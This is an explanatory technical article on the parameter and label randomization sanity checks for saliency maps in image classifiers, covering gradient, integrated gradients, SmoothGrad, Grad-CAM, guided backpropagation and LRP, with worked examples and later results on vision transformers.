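# Sanity checks for saliency maps: do they depend on what the network has learned?

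## What is a saliency map, and what do the sanity checks ask of it?

A saliency map is an array of scores, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature matters for a neural network's output. For an image, the features are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap beside the picture. A saliency method, often called an attribution method, is the procedure that takes a network and an input and returns such a map. Engineers use the maps to debug classifiers and look for bias, and doctors can use them to see which part of a scan led to a prediction. All of these uses assume that the map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing that assumption in two ways, by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and by training the network on shuffled labels. What the tests can show depends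 on how each method computes its scores.

### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a stack of layers. In the standard convolutional design, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe, each layer applies a set of learned filters to the output of the layer below. It then passes the results through rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Many layers also keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step known as max pooling. A convolution is a matrix multiplication once the image has been rearranged into columns, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, can write the whole network as one nested formula:

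$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\ldots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\ldots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\phi$ is the ReLU, and the $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases that training adjusts. Whatever the network has learned from its data is stored in these weights and biases.

The network outputs one raw score, the logit $S_c(x)$, for each class $c$. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_k \exp S_k$. Saliency methods usually start from the logit because the probability of "dog" can rise even if only the score for "cat" has fallen.

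The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to the input contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the logit changes when only that pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these numbers in a single backward pass. It starts at the logit and works back layer by layer, multiplying by the weights along the way.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a saliency map. They began with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the slope of that function is the gradient:

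$$M_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

For colour images they took the largest absolute value across the three channels. A signed map keeps the sign of each score, while an absolute map keeps only its size. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute maps were clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They thought this was probably because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark background give gradients of opposite sign, even though both are balls.

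### Methods that keep the true gradient

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$M_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In a linear model without a bias the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. The drawback, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, is that a pixel with value zero always scores zero. If black is coded as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, however well the classifier recognises it.

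Both formulas use the slope at the input alone, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat from $x=1$ onwards, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input:

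$$M_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so its average is one half. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1. The result illustrates completeness, the property that the scores always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$.

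Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives each feature one half with the baseline $(0,0)$, but gives the second feature everything with the baseline $(1,0)$. The 2017 paper also argued that its axioms uniquely identify integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method within a class of methods.

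SmoothGrad addresses a different trouble. Gradient maps look noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues showed that a pixel's derivative can swing sharply between two images that no human could tell apart. They therefore add random noise to the image many times and average the resulting maps:

$$M_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well in their trials, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. $M$ can be any of the maps above. A variant called VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

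Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the gradient only down to the last convolutional layer, whose output is a set of small grids $A^k$, one for each filter. The method averages the gradient over each grid to obtain a weight for it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{\text{GC}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

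where $Z$ is the number of positions in a grid. The result is a coarse map, which software enlarges to the size of the image.

### Methods that change the backward pass

A modified backpropagation method sends a score backwards using different rules from the true gradient's. Zeiler and Fergus built the oldest one covered here, DeconvNet, to show which input pattern excites a given unit. DeconvNet sets every other activation in the unit's layer to zero, then runs the layers in reverse. To reverse a layer, it undoes any pooling using a record of where each maximum was, applies a ReLU to the backward signal, and applies the transposed filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs.

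Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combines the two treatments of the ReLU. Let $z$ be the number that enters a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. The signal that continues downwards is

- $R$ if $z>0$, otherwise 0, for the true gradient;
- $R$ if $R>0$, otherwise 0, for DeconvNet;
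- $R$ if both $z>0$ and $R>0$, otherwise 0, for guided backpropagation.

Suppose a unit receives two pixels with weights 3 and −1, so $z = 3x_1 - x_2$. With $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, $z$ is 1 and the unit is active. If the unit feeds the logit with weight −2, it counts as evidence against the class, and $R$ is −2. The true gradient multiplies −2 by the two input weights, which gives the pixels −6 and +2. These values are correct. For example, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the logit by 0.6. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal to zero, so both pixels get zero even though the logit depends on both. The other cases follow from changing the sign of the outgoing weight, or raising $x_2$ to 4 so that $z$ becomes −1.

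| $z$ | $R$ | True gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| +1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same filter acts at every ReLU in the network. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel is prominent in the guided map only if it is linked to the output by a path on which every ReLU is active and every partial derivative is positive. Springenberg and colleagues dropped the negative signals because these come from units that lower the activation they wanted to visualize, and they obtained much sharper images. They also stated that neither their rule nor DeconvNet's computes a true gradient.

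Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map elementwise by the guided backpropagation map, $M_{\text{GGC}} = M_{\text{GC}} \odot M_{\text{GBP}}$. The coarse Grad-CAM map highlights a region for the class, and all the fine detail inside that region comes from guided backpropagation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer to the pixels, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The basic form keeps the total the same at every layer, while variants add a small constant to the denominator used to calculate each share or favour positive contributions. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, then divides the difference in output among the input features so that their scores sum to that difference. Adebayo and colleagues note that common versions of both methods reduce to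 gradient times input for ReLU networks without biases and with a zero reference.

### The invariance argument

Every saliency method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that do not affect its map. Some are desirable, such as the one Sundararajan and colleagues require: two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same map, even if their internals differ. An invariance is harmful when it conflicts with the task. Someone debugging a classifier wants to find out what is wrong with its particular weights, and a map that would look the same with any other weights cannot help. A map that reflects only the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers before any training, may still be useful for other tasks where knowledge of the architecture is enough.

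Each of the two tests checks for one such invariance. The parameter randomization test compares the map from a trained network with the map from the same network after some or all of its weights have been replaced with random numbers. The label randomization test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from a network of the same architecture trained on shuffled labels. In either test, if the map barely changes, that is evidence against the method.

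Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the demand with the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$. Suppose training produced the weights $(4, -1)$ and a random draw replaces them with $(-0.5, 2)$. In the new map, the second feature has the larger magnitude and both signs have flipped. The map has to change because the two weights fully determine the function. SmoothGrad gives the same map as the gradient here, since the slope is equal everywhere. Integrated gradients gives $(x-\bar{x})\odot w$, which depends on both the weights and the input. (The 2018 paper prints half that amount, which would violate completeness, but its argument doesn't depend on the factor.) A procedure that returned the input image itself would give the same map before and after the weights changed.

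### Why looking at the maps is not enough

Before 2018, the usual way to judge a saliency method was to look at its pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey of the field, calls this a major limitation of visualization, since the people inspecting the pictures had usually developed the method themselves. Smilkov and colleagues judged maps by eye because, they said, no true map exists to compare them with. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, and whether the map for "monkey" avoided the spoon in the same photograph.

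That standard assumes that the network relies on the object, which may not be true. A classifier can recognise a butterfly by the leaf it sits on, and then a map that highlights only the butterfly is wrong, even if it looks tidy. Even the scattered specks in a gradient map might accurately show what an odd network relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when a map looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the model or the method is at fault. Deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in the score does not fully settle the question, since the score may drop just because the training data contained no images altered in this way.

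Wang and colleagues explain that a single prediction has to be divided among as many unknown scores as there are features, so infinitely many saliency maps have scores that add up to it. With two pixels and an output of 10, the maps $(5,5)$, $(9,1)$ and $(12,-2)$ all fit. Sharpness is no better as evidence that a map reflects the network, because an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like some saliency maps.

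The randomization tests compare a method's map for the trained network with its map for a random one, so they don't require knowing the correct map for either. They assume only that the two correct maps differ, which is hard to deny when one network recognises birds and the other does no better than chance.

### A necessary condition

Sensitivity to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for a map to explain what those weights do. For example, a method could use the weights to seed a random number generator and print the output as a heatmap. Changing any weight would change the picture completely, so the method would pass the parameter randomization test, but the heatmap would explain nothing about what the weights do. Sarpong and Commey class both tests as necessary but not sufficient, and Wang and colleagues say much the same about axioms such as completeness.

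Passing the checks therefore supports a weaker conclusion than failing them. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed in 2018, which was a reason not to debug a network with them. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but this only removed one objection to them and did not show whether their maps put the scores on the right pixels.

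## What happens to the maps when the network's weights are randomized?

The parameter randomization test first appeared in a short workshop paper, before the better-known conference paper of the same year. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps at each step. The maps from the random networks looked much like those from the trained ones, and were also similar by rank correlation.

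Their explanation was that the maps mostly reflect a network's lower layers. Write the network as $f(g(x;\gamma);\theta)$, where $g$ is the computation in the lower layers, with weights $\gamma$, and $f$ is the computation in the upper layers, with weights $\theta$. They proposed that the map for an input $x$ has the form

$$M(x) \propto h(g(x;\gamma))$$

where $h$ stands for the particular saliency method. The upper weights $\theta$ do not appear in this formula, so replacing them would leave the map as it was. Replacing $\gamma$ might also change little, they thought, because the architecture largely determines which simple patterns the lower layers pick up.

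Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however much of the network was randomized. For the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original maps fell at first as more of the network was randomized, then held fairly steady, especially through the middle layers.

The NeurIPS 2018 conference paper replaced the workshop paper. Michael Muelly and Moritz Hardt joined the four original authors, Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and Been Kim. The new version added the label randomization test, another dataset and more ways of comparing two maps. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in a notice on the workshop paper that the new version also addressed concerns raised by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, whose main complaint was about the treatment of signs. They also narrowed their claim. The workshop title covers local explanation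 methods in general, but in the conference paper they claim only that some saliency methods are independent of the model.

### How to run the test

The test needs a trained classifier, a set of images and a saliency method. It involves no further training.

1. Compute a map for each image from the trained network, and note which class's logit the map explains.
2. Replace the weights of one or more layers with fresh random draws. Adebayo and colleagues used a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve without its extreme values. For their small convolutional network it had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Draws from a uniform distribution gave the same results.
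3. Compute the maps again for the same images and classes, with the method's settings unchanged.
4. Score how similar the two maps are for each image, and average the scores over all images.

Step 2 has three versions. The first, full randomization, replaces the weights in every layer at once, which shows whether the map depends on any of the learned weights. The second, cascading randomization, randomizes the layers one at a time from the output layer down, keeping each one random as it moves to the next. After three rounds, for example, the top three layers are random and the rest keep their trained weights. This shows how far down the randomization has to reach before the map changes.

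A cascade cannot isolate the effect of a lower layer, because all the layers above it are already random. Independent randomization instead randomizes one layer at a time while all the others keep their trained weights. The appendix to the conference paper also includes a cascade that starts at the input.

A tiny network shows what a cascade can reveal. Suppose it has two pixels, two hidden ReLU units and one logit. The hidden units have input weights $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, and they feed the logit with weights 4 and −1. For the image $(1,2)$ both units are active, so the gradient map is

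$$4\,(3,-1) - 1\,(-1,2) = (13,-6)$$

The first step of the cascade replaces only the output weights. If the new weights are 1 and −3, the gradient map becomes $(3,-1) - 3\,(-1,2) = (6,-7)$. The pixel with the larger magnitude is now the second instead of the first.

Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal to the second unit in both cases, so its map is $(12,-4)$ before the change and $(3,-1)$ after it. The new map is a quarter of the old one, and since software usually scales each heatmap to its own maximum, the two heatmaps would look identical. In this example, the guided heatmap changes only at the next step, when the cascade reaches the hidden layer. If the random draw had made the first output weight negative and the second positive, guided backpropagation would have kept the second unit's signal instead, and the heatmap would have changed at this step.

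### The networks and the similarity scores

The main experiment used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier built from blocks that each contain filters of several sizes. Adebayo and colleagues took a publicly available trained copy whose five best guesses included the right label 93.9 per cent of the time (its top-5 accuracy). Each of the 17 steps in their cascade replaced all the filter weights and biases in one block, along with its batch-normalization variables, which rescale the block's signals.

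They also trained two small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes). The first was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, of 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units and a ten-way output. It reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on test images. The second was a multilayer perceptron, which connected every pixel to a layer of 2,500 units, followed by a layer of 1,500 units and ten outputs. It reached 98.7 per cent.

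The earlier version of the experiment, in the workshop paper, used 200 images per dataset. The ImageNet images came from ten very different classes, including banjos and scuba diving. The maps for a junco, a small bird, appear beside the network's accuracy after each step of the cascade, starting from 97 per cent with the trained weights, so a reader can see how badly the network was performing when it produced each map.

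The workshop paper compared maps with one score, the Spearman rank correlation. The authors chose it because people use a map mainly for its ranking of the pixels. For $n$ pixels without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other. If four pixels have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 before randomization and 2, 1, 4, 3 afterwards, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.6. Multiplying a whole map by a positive number changes none of the ranks, so the score is unaffected when small random weights produce very small gradients.

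The conference paper used four scores:

- Spearman correlation between the absolute maps
- Spearman correlation between the signed maps
- SSIM, calculated over windows five pixels wide
- the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG, which record how strongly edges run in each direction within cells of 16 by 16 pixels.

The authors applied SSIM and HOG only to the ImageNet maps, since both scores suit natural photographs better than digits on a plain background.

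"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" calibrates the low end of its similarity scores by comparing gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four scores came out within 0.002 of zero. Pairs of noise images also scored close to zero, although the HOG score reached 0.078 for uniform noise. Two maps of the same photograph, however, may score well above zero just because both contain the outline of a bird, while noise contains no shapes. The comparison with noise therefore does not show how low a score must fall for a method to pass, and the paper sets no threshold.

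### What happened to each method's maps

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. In a report on the submitted draft, published by NIPS (2018), one referee wrote that both methods' maps changed drastically as soon as the first layer was randomized, then became different and suitably noisy as more layers were randomized.

Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, keeping the object's outline and fine detail even as the classifier lost its ability to recognise anything. Randomizing any single layer also made little difference. For one skeletal X-ray, Adebayo and colleagues found the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one virtually indistinguishable.

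They reported the same outcome for Guided Grad-CAM, but the evidence for it is weaker. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, which did change, so the highlighted region should have moved even if the fine detail survived. The same referee for NIPS noticed that the draft's Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures. In one example, the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner, so the product should have been zero there too, but the printed map was not. The referee concluded that the Guided Grad-CAM maps appeared to be incorrect. This criticism concerned the draft and does not affect the result for guided backpropagation.

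Integrated gradients and gradient times input can pass or fail, depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values. Their maps still looked like the photograph, and a viewer could recognise the object after many blocks had become random. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero once the top layers were random. Both observations can be true because each method multiplies a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline. If a bright pixel has the value 0.9 and its gradient changes from +2 to −2, gradient times input changes from +1.8 to −1.8. The pixel moves from one end of the signed ranking to the other, but it is as prominent as before in a map of absolute values.

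The appendix extends the cascade on MNIST to DeepLIFT and $\epsilon$-LRP, the LRP variant with a small constant in the denominator. It plots the Spearman correlation both with and without absolute values, as for the other methods. Since DeepLIFT and $\epsilon$-LRP both approximate gradient times input in ReLU networks, the same caution applies to their scores. Most of each MNIST image is black, and gradient times input always scores black pixels at zero, so the trained and random maps must agree across the whole background. Another NIPS referee argued that the special role of zero was the real problem with these methods and that their resistance to randomization was a side effect.

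The referee reports also help explain some of the checks in the published paper. One referee said the draft compared maps only by eye and by rank correlation. A second wanted more quantitative evidence and rated the paper slightly below the acceptance threshold. The referees also asked which distribution the random weights came from, what would happen if the cascade were reversed, and how DeepLIFT and LRP would perform. The published version covers all these points. After the authors' reply, the third referee raised their score to 8, partly because the revision included more methods.

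### What the authors concluded

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method which fails the tests is inadequate for any task that depends on the model or its training data, such as debugging a model, finding outliers in the data or explaining the relationship a model has learned between inputs and outputs. They also concluded that judging methods by eye can favour those whose maps look compelling but have little to do with the model.

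"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" does not rank the methods, and its conclusion recommends none, although the third referee had asked for a summary of recommended methods and considered this important. The conclusion describes the work as a "stepping stone" towards stricter evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and suggests that other transformations of models and data should be studied in the same way. This restraint suits the evidence, because the experiments covered only networks that take images as input and a selection of methods chosen, according to the workshop paper, for ease of implementation, running time and memory.

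### Results on newer networks

Several groups ran versions of the test in 2025 and 2026, often to check their own methods. Many used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from them through a mechanism called attention.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer called HiT whose class scores are sums of contributions from individual patches, and these contributions form the saliency map. They randomized the layers cumulatively from the output down and measured the absolute rank and Pearson correlations between the original and new maps. Both fell below 0.5 and then levelled off, with rank correlation falling more steeply when the classification layer was randomized. HiT's maps therefore depend on its weights, especially those of the last layer. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the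 wrong patches, so the test cannot support the paper's claim that low similarity is a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses.

*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) describes a cascading randomization of the linear layers in the attention modules of DeiT-small, a vision transformer with twelve blocks. The attention maps broke down. The evidence consists of example pictures without a similarity score. Pictures are more convincing as evidence that a map changed than as evidence that it stayed the same, because a map that has visibly broken down has certainly changed.

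Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They randomized ten layers chosen at random, rather than in a cascade, and used 32 pet photographs for each random seed. They defined the change in a map as $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between the old map and the new one. All five methods showed moderate to high change on both convolutional networks and transformers.

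Maps generally changed more for larger convolutional networks than for smaller ones. They changed more for ResNet-101 than for ResNet-18 with every method except Grad-CAM. This is surprising at first, because ten randomized layers make up over half of an 18-layer network but only a tenth of a 101-layer one. The comparison does not show why, because the networks differ in many ways besides depth. Another limitation is that the formula counts a map as unchanged if all its scores have changed sign, because $r=-1$ in that case.

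*FedXCrop* (2026) reports the Spearman correlation after each step of a cascade through a crop-disease classifier, averaged over 40 pictures of apple leaves. The rows run from the output layer towards the input, and in each row the layers listed above it are also randomized.

| Layers randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| + block 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
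| + blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| + blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| + blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| + blocks 0–5 (whole network) | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM's map changes at the first step, as it did in 2018. SmoothGrad's map stays close to the original until blocks 14 to 17 are randomized, when its similarity to the original drops sharply. This drop shows that the map depends on learned weights, but far more on those in the middle of the network than on those at the top. *FedXCrop* treats SmoothGrad's result as a partial failure and attributes much of the map to simple image structure unrelated to learning. The table supports a weaker claim, because only the 0.26 that remains when the whole network is random has to come from something other than training.

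Some recent methods produce maps that change as little under randomization as those of guided backpropagation did. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a form of relevance propagation, on VGG16, an older convolutional network. Replacing the weights of the last three layers with Gaussian noise left the SplitLRP maps almost unchanged, with a HOG score of about 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. Maps calculated at a deep layer changed more than those calculated at early layers. The convolutional layers kept their trained weights, so the experiment shows that the maps barely depend on the weights of the last three layers, but not how they would respond to changes in earlier layers.

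The score used to compare maps can also make a method appear to fail the check. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized all the weights of a compact vision transformer and compared the maps from before and after, using maps that the model produces as part of its own calculations. Their cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was still 0.963. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Smooth maps with only positive scores easily produce this combination. For example, the maps $(10,11,12)$ and $(12,11,10)$ rank their patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Among the methods, integrated gradients had the largest drop in cosine similarity, to 0.628.

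*Playing the network backward* (2026) looks at the calculation behind the map as well as the map itself. It treats the backward pass as a game in which a score travels from the logit to the pixels along many possible paths, each with a certain probability. If $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$ are the path probabilities in the trained and randomized networks, the distance between them is

$$H = \sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

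where $\zeta$ runs over the paths. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two networks have no path in common. In a cascade, it jumped with the first random layer and then stayed near the level for a completely random network.

The maps changed much less than the paths of the backward pass. When all the weights of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were randomized, the basic version of the method in *Playing the network backward*, which is equivalent to a variant of LRP, produced maps with an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested on that network. On VGG-16, the correlation for $\epsilon$-LRP was 0.341. A backward pass can therefore take almost entirely different paths through a network and still assign similar totals to the pixels. *Playing the network backward* acknowledges that the maps fail the test. The calculation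 behind them does depend on the weights, but someone debugging a classifier normally sees only the map.

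## What happens when the network is trained on shuffled labels, or asked about a different class?

Training adapts a network's filters to the general look of its images and also connects those images to labels. A saliency map could depend on the filters but not on the labels. The parameter randomization test cannot show whether it does, because a network with random weights has learned neither.

The label randomization test breaks only the connection between images and labels. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, if the explanation for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how the scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

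### Training a network to memorize

The test has four steps:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that each label occurs as often as before but no longer matches its image.
2. Train a new network of the same architecture on the shuffled labels until it gets more than 95 per cent of them right.
3. Confirm that its accuracy on test images is no better than guessing, which means about 10 per cent with ten classes.
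4. Compute maps for the same test images from this network and from the properly trained one, then compare them.

No rule connects the images to the shuffled labels, so the network can reach 95 per cent training accuracy only by memorizing individual images. If training stopped much earlier, the network might still resemble an untrained one, and the test would add little to the weight randomization test.

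It was once surprising that networks could learn random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) trained standard networks on random labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A small version of Inception got every training label right, but only 9.78 per cent of the test labels. With true labels and the same settings, it got 85.75 per cent of the test labels right. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. Zhang and colleagues wanted to show that existing theories could not explain why trained networks do well on new images. Adebayo and colleagues, including Moritz Hardt, who also worked on the earlier paper, adapted the procedure to saliency maps.

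### What happened to the maps

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using the small convolutional network and the multilayer perceptron from their weight experiments. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained easy to see. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the black background has the value zero, and was similar on Fashion-MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who looked only at these maps could mistake them for legitimate explanations, even though the network had only memorized random labels.

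The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The method therefore produced a plausible picture of a zero for a network that could not recognise one. This is weaker evidence against the method than the weight test, because a memorising network also has to use the strokes. Only the strokes distinguish one image from another on a black background. A correct map for that network would therefore also cover parts of the digit, though perhaps different parts or with different signs.

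In the weight test, by contrast, the guided maps had hardly changed. A software error may account for part of this difference. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the randomization reached the early layers. In their experiments, the guided backpropagation map still stayed the same after they randomized the last layer. The main finding therefore holds, but the 2018 paper went too far in claiming that these maps never change, however much of the network is random.

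### What the memorizing network still learns

A network trained on random labels learns nothing about the classes, but it does learn about the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, worked out part of what it learns. Let $x$ be a small image patch with mean $\mu_x$, written as a list of pixel values, and let $w$ be a first-layer filter after training. Two matrices describe how the patches and the filters vary:

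$$\Sigma_x = \mathbb{E}[(x-\mu_x)(x-\mu_x)^T], \qquad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}[ww^T]$$

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma_x$ are the principal components of the data, the separate directions in which patches vary. For two neighbouring pixels with equal variance and similar brightness, these are $(1,1)$, a change in overall brightness, and $(1,-1)$, an edge. Maennel and colleagues proved that if the inputs are Gaussian and the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the filters line up with these same directions after training on random labels. The filters' variance along each direction depends on the patches' variance along it.

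With both random and true labels, the filters also lined up with the data on CIFAR-10, even though real photographs are not Gaussian. Intuitively, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels gives almost no information about the label, so the labels make little difference to this part of the learning.

These features can help later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 other images. It learned the new images faster than a network trained from scratch, even after they rescaled the weights to their original size. With a different starting scale for the weights and a different number of random classes, the earlier training slowed the later training. They attribute the slowdown to the later layers, where many units had become so specialized that few new images activated them.

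The two networks in the label randomization test may therefore have similar lower layers and differ mainly in their upper ones. A map that accurately reflects the lower layers can look similar for both networks, so some similarity does not show that a method has failed. To judge how much similarity to expect, one can train another network on the true labels from different starting weights. The maps from the two networks trained on true labels should resemble each other more than either set resembles the maps from the network trained on shuffled labels.

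The test's advantage over weight randomization is that it compares two networks trained in the same way on the same images. If their maps differ by more than the usual variation between training runs, the labels are responsible. The main drawback is the additional training run, which takes little compute for MNIST but a lot for ImageNet. Some training settings also make it harder for a network to memorize shuffled labels. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet, an older image classifier, failed to fit random labels when they used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If training on shuffled labels requires removing such a penalty, the network with true labels should also be trained without it, so that the two training runs differ only in their labels.

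### Explaining a different class

A cheaper check needs neither training nor random weights. It keeps the network and the image and computes the map for a different class's logit, which takes one more backward pass. If $h$ contains the activations of the last hidden layer and $w_c$ the output weights for class $c$, then, leaving out the bias,

$$S_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x)$$

Changing the class replaces $w_c$ with another set of trained weights. In the two-pixel network from the weight test, suppose the output weights 1 and −3 belong to a second class instead of coming from a random draw. The most important pixel in the gradient map then differs between the two classes, but the two guided backpropagation heatmaps look identical, so they can't help a user understand why the network preferred one class to the other.

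In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) used VGG-16 and a photograph of a tabby cat to compute maps for the highest logit and for several others chosen at random. The gradient map changed greatly from one logit to another, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

They then measured the distance between the maps for two random logits, averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images. It was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. The same was true in a VGG-16 with random weights, whose logits are unrelated to real classes. A large distance therefore shows only that a map depends on the chosen logit.

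Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed.

Sixt and colleagues extended the comparison to more methods. For 200 validation images, they used SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The scores were very close to 1 for guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and several other modified backpropagation methods, whose rules lose most of the class information before it reaches the pixels. The remaining methods, including DeepLIFT, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

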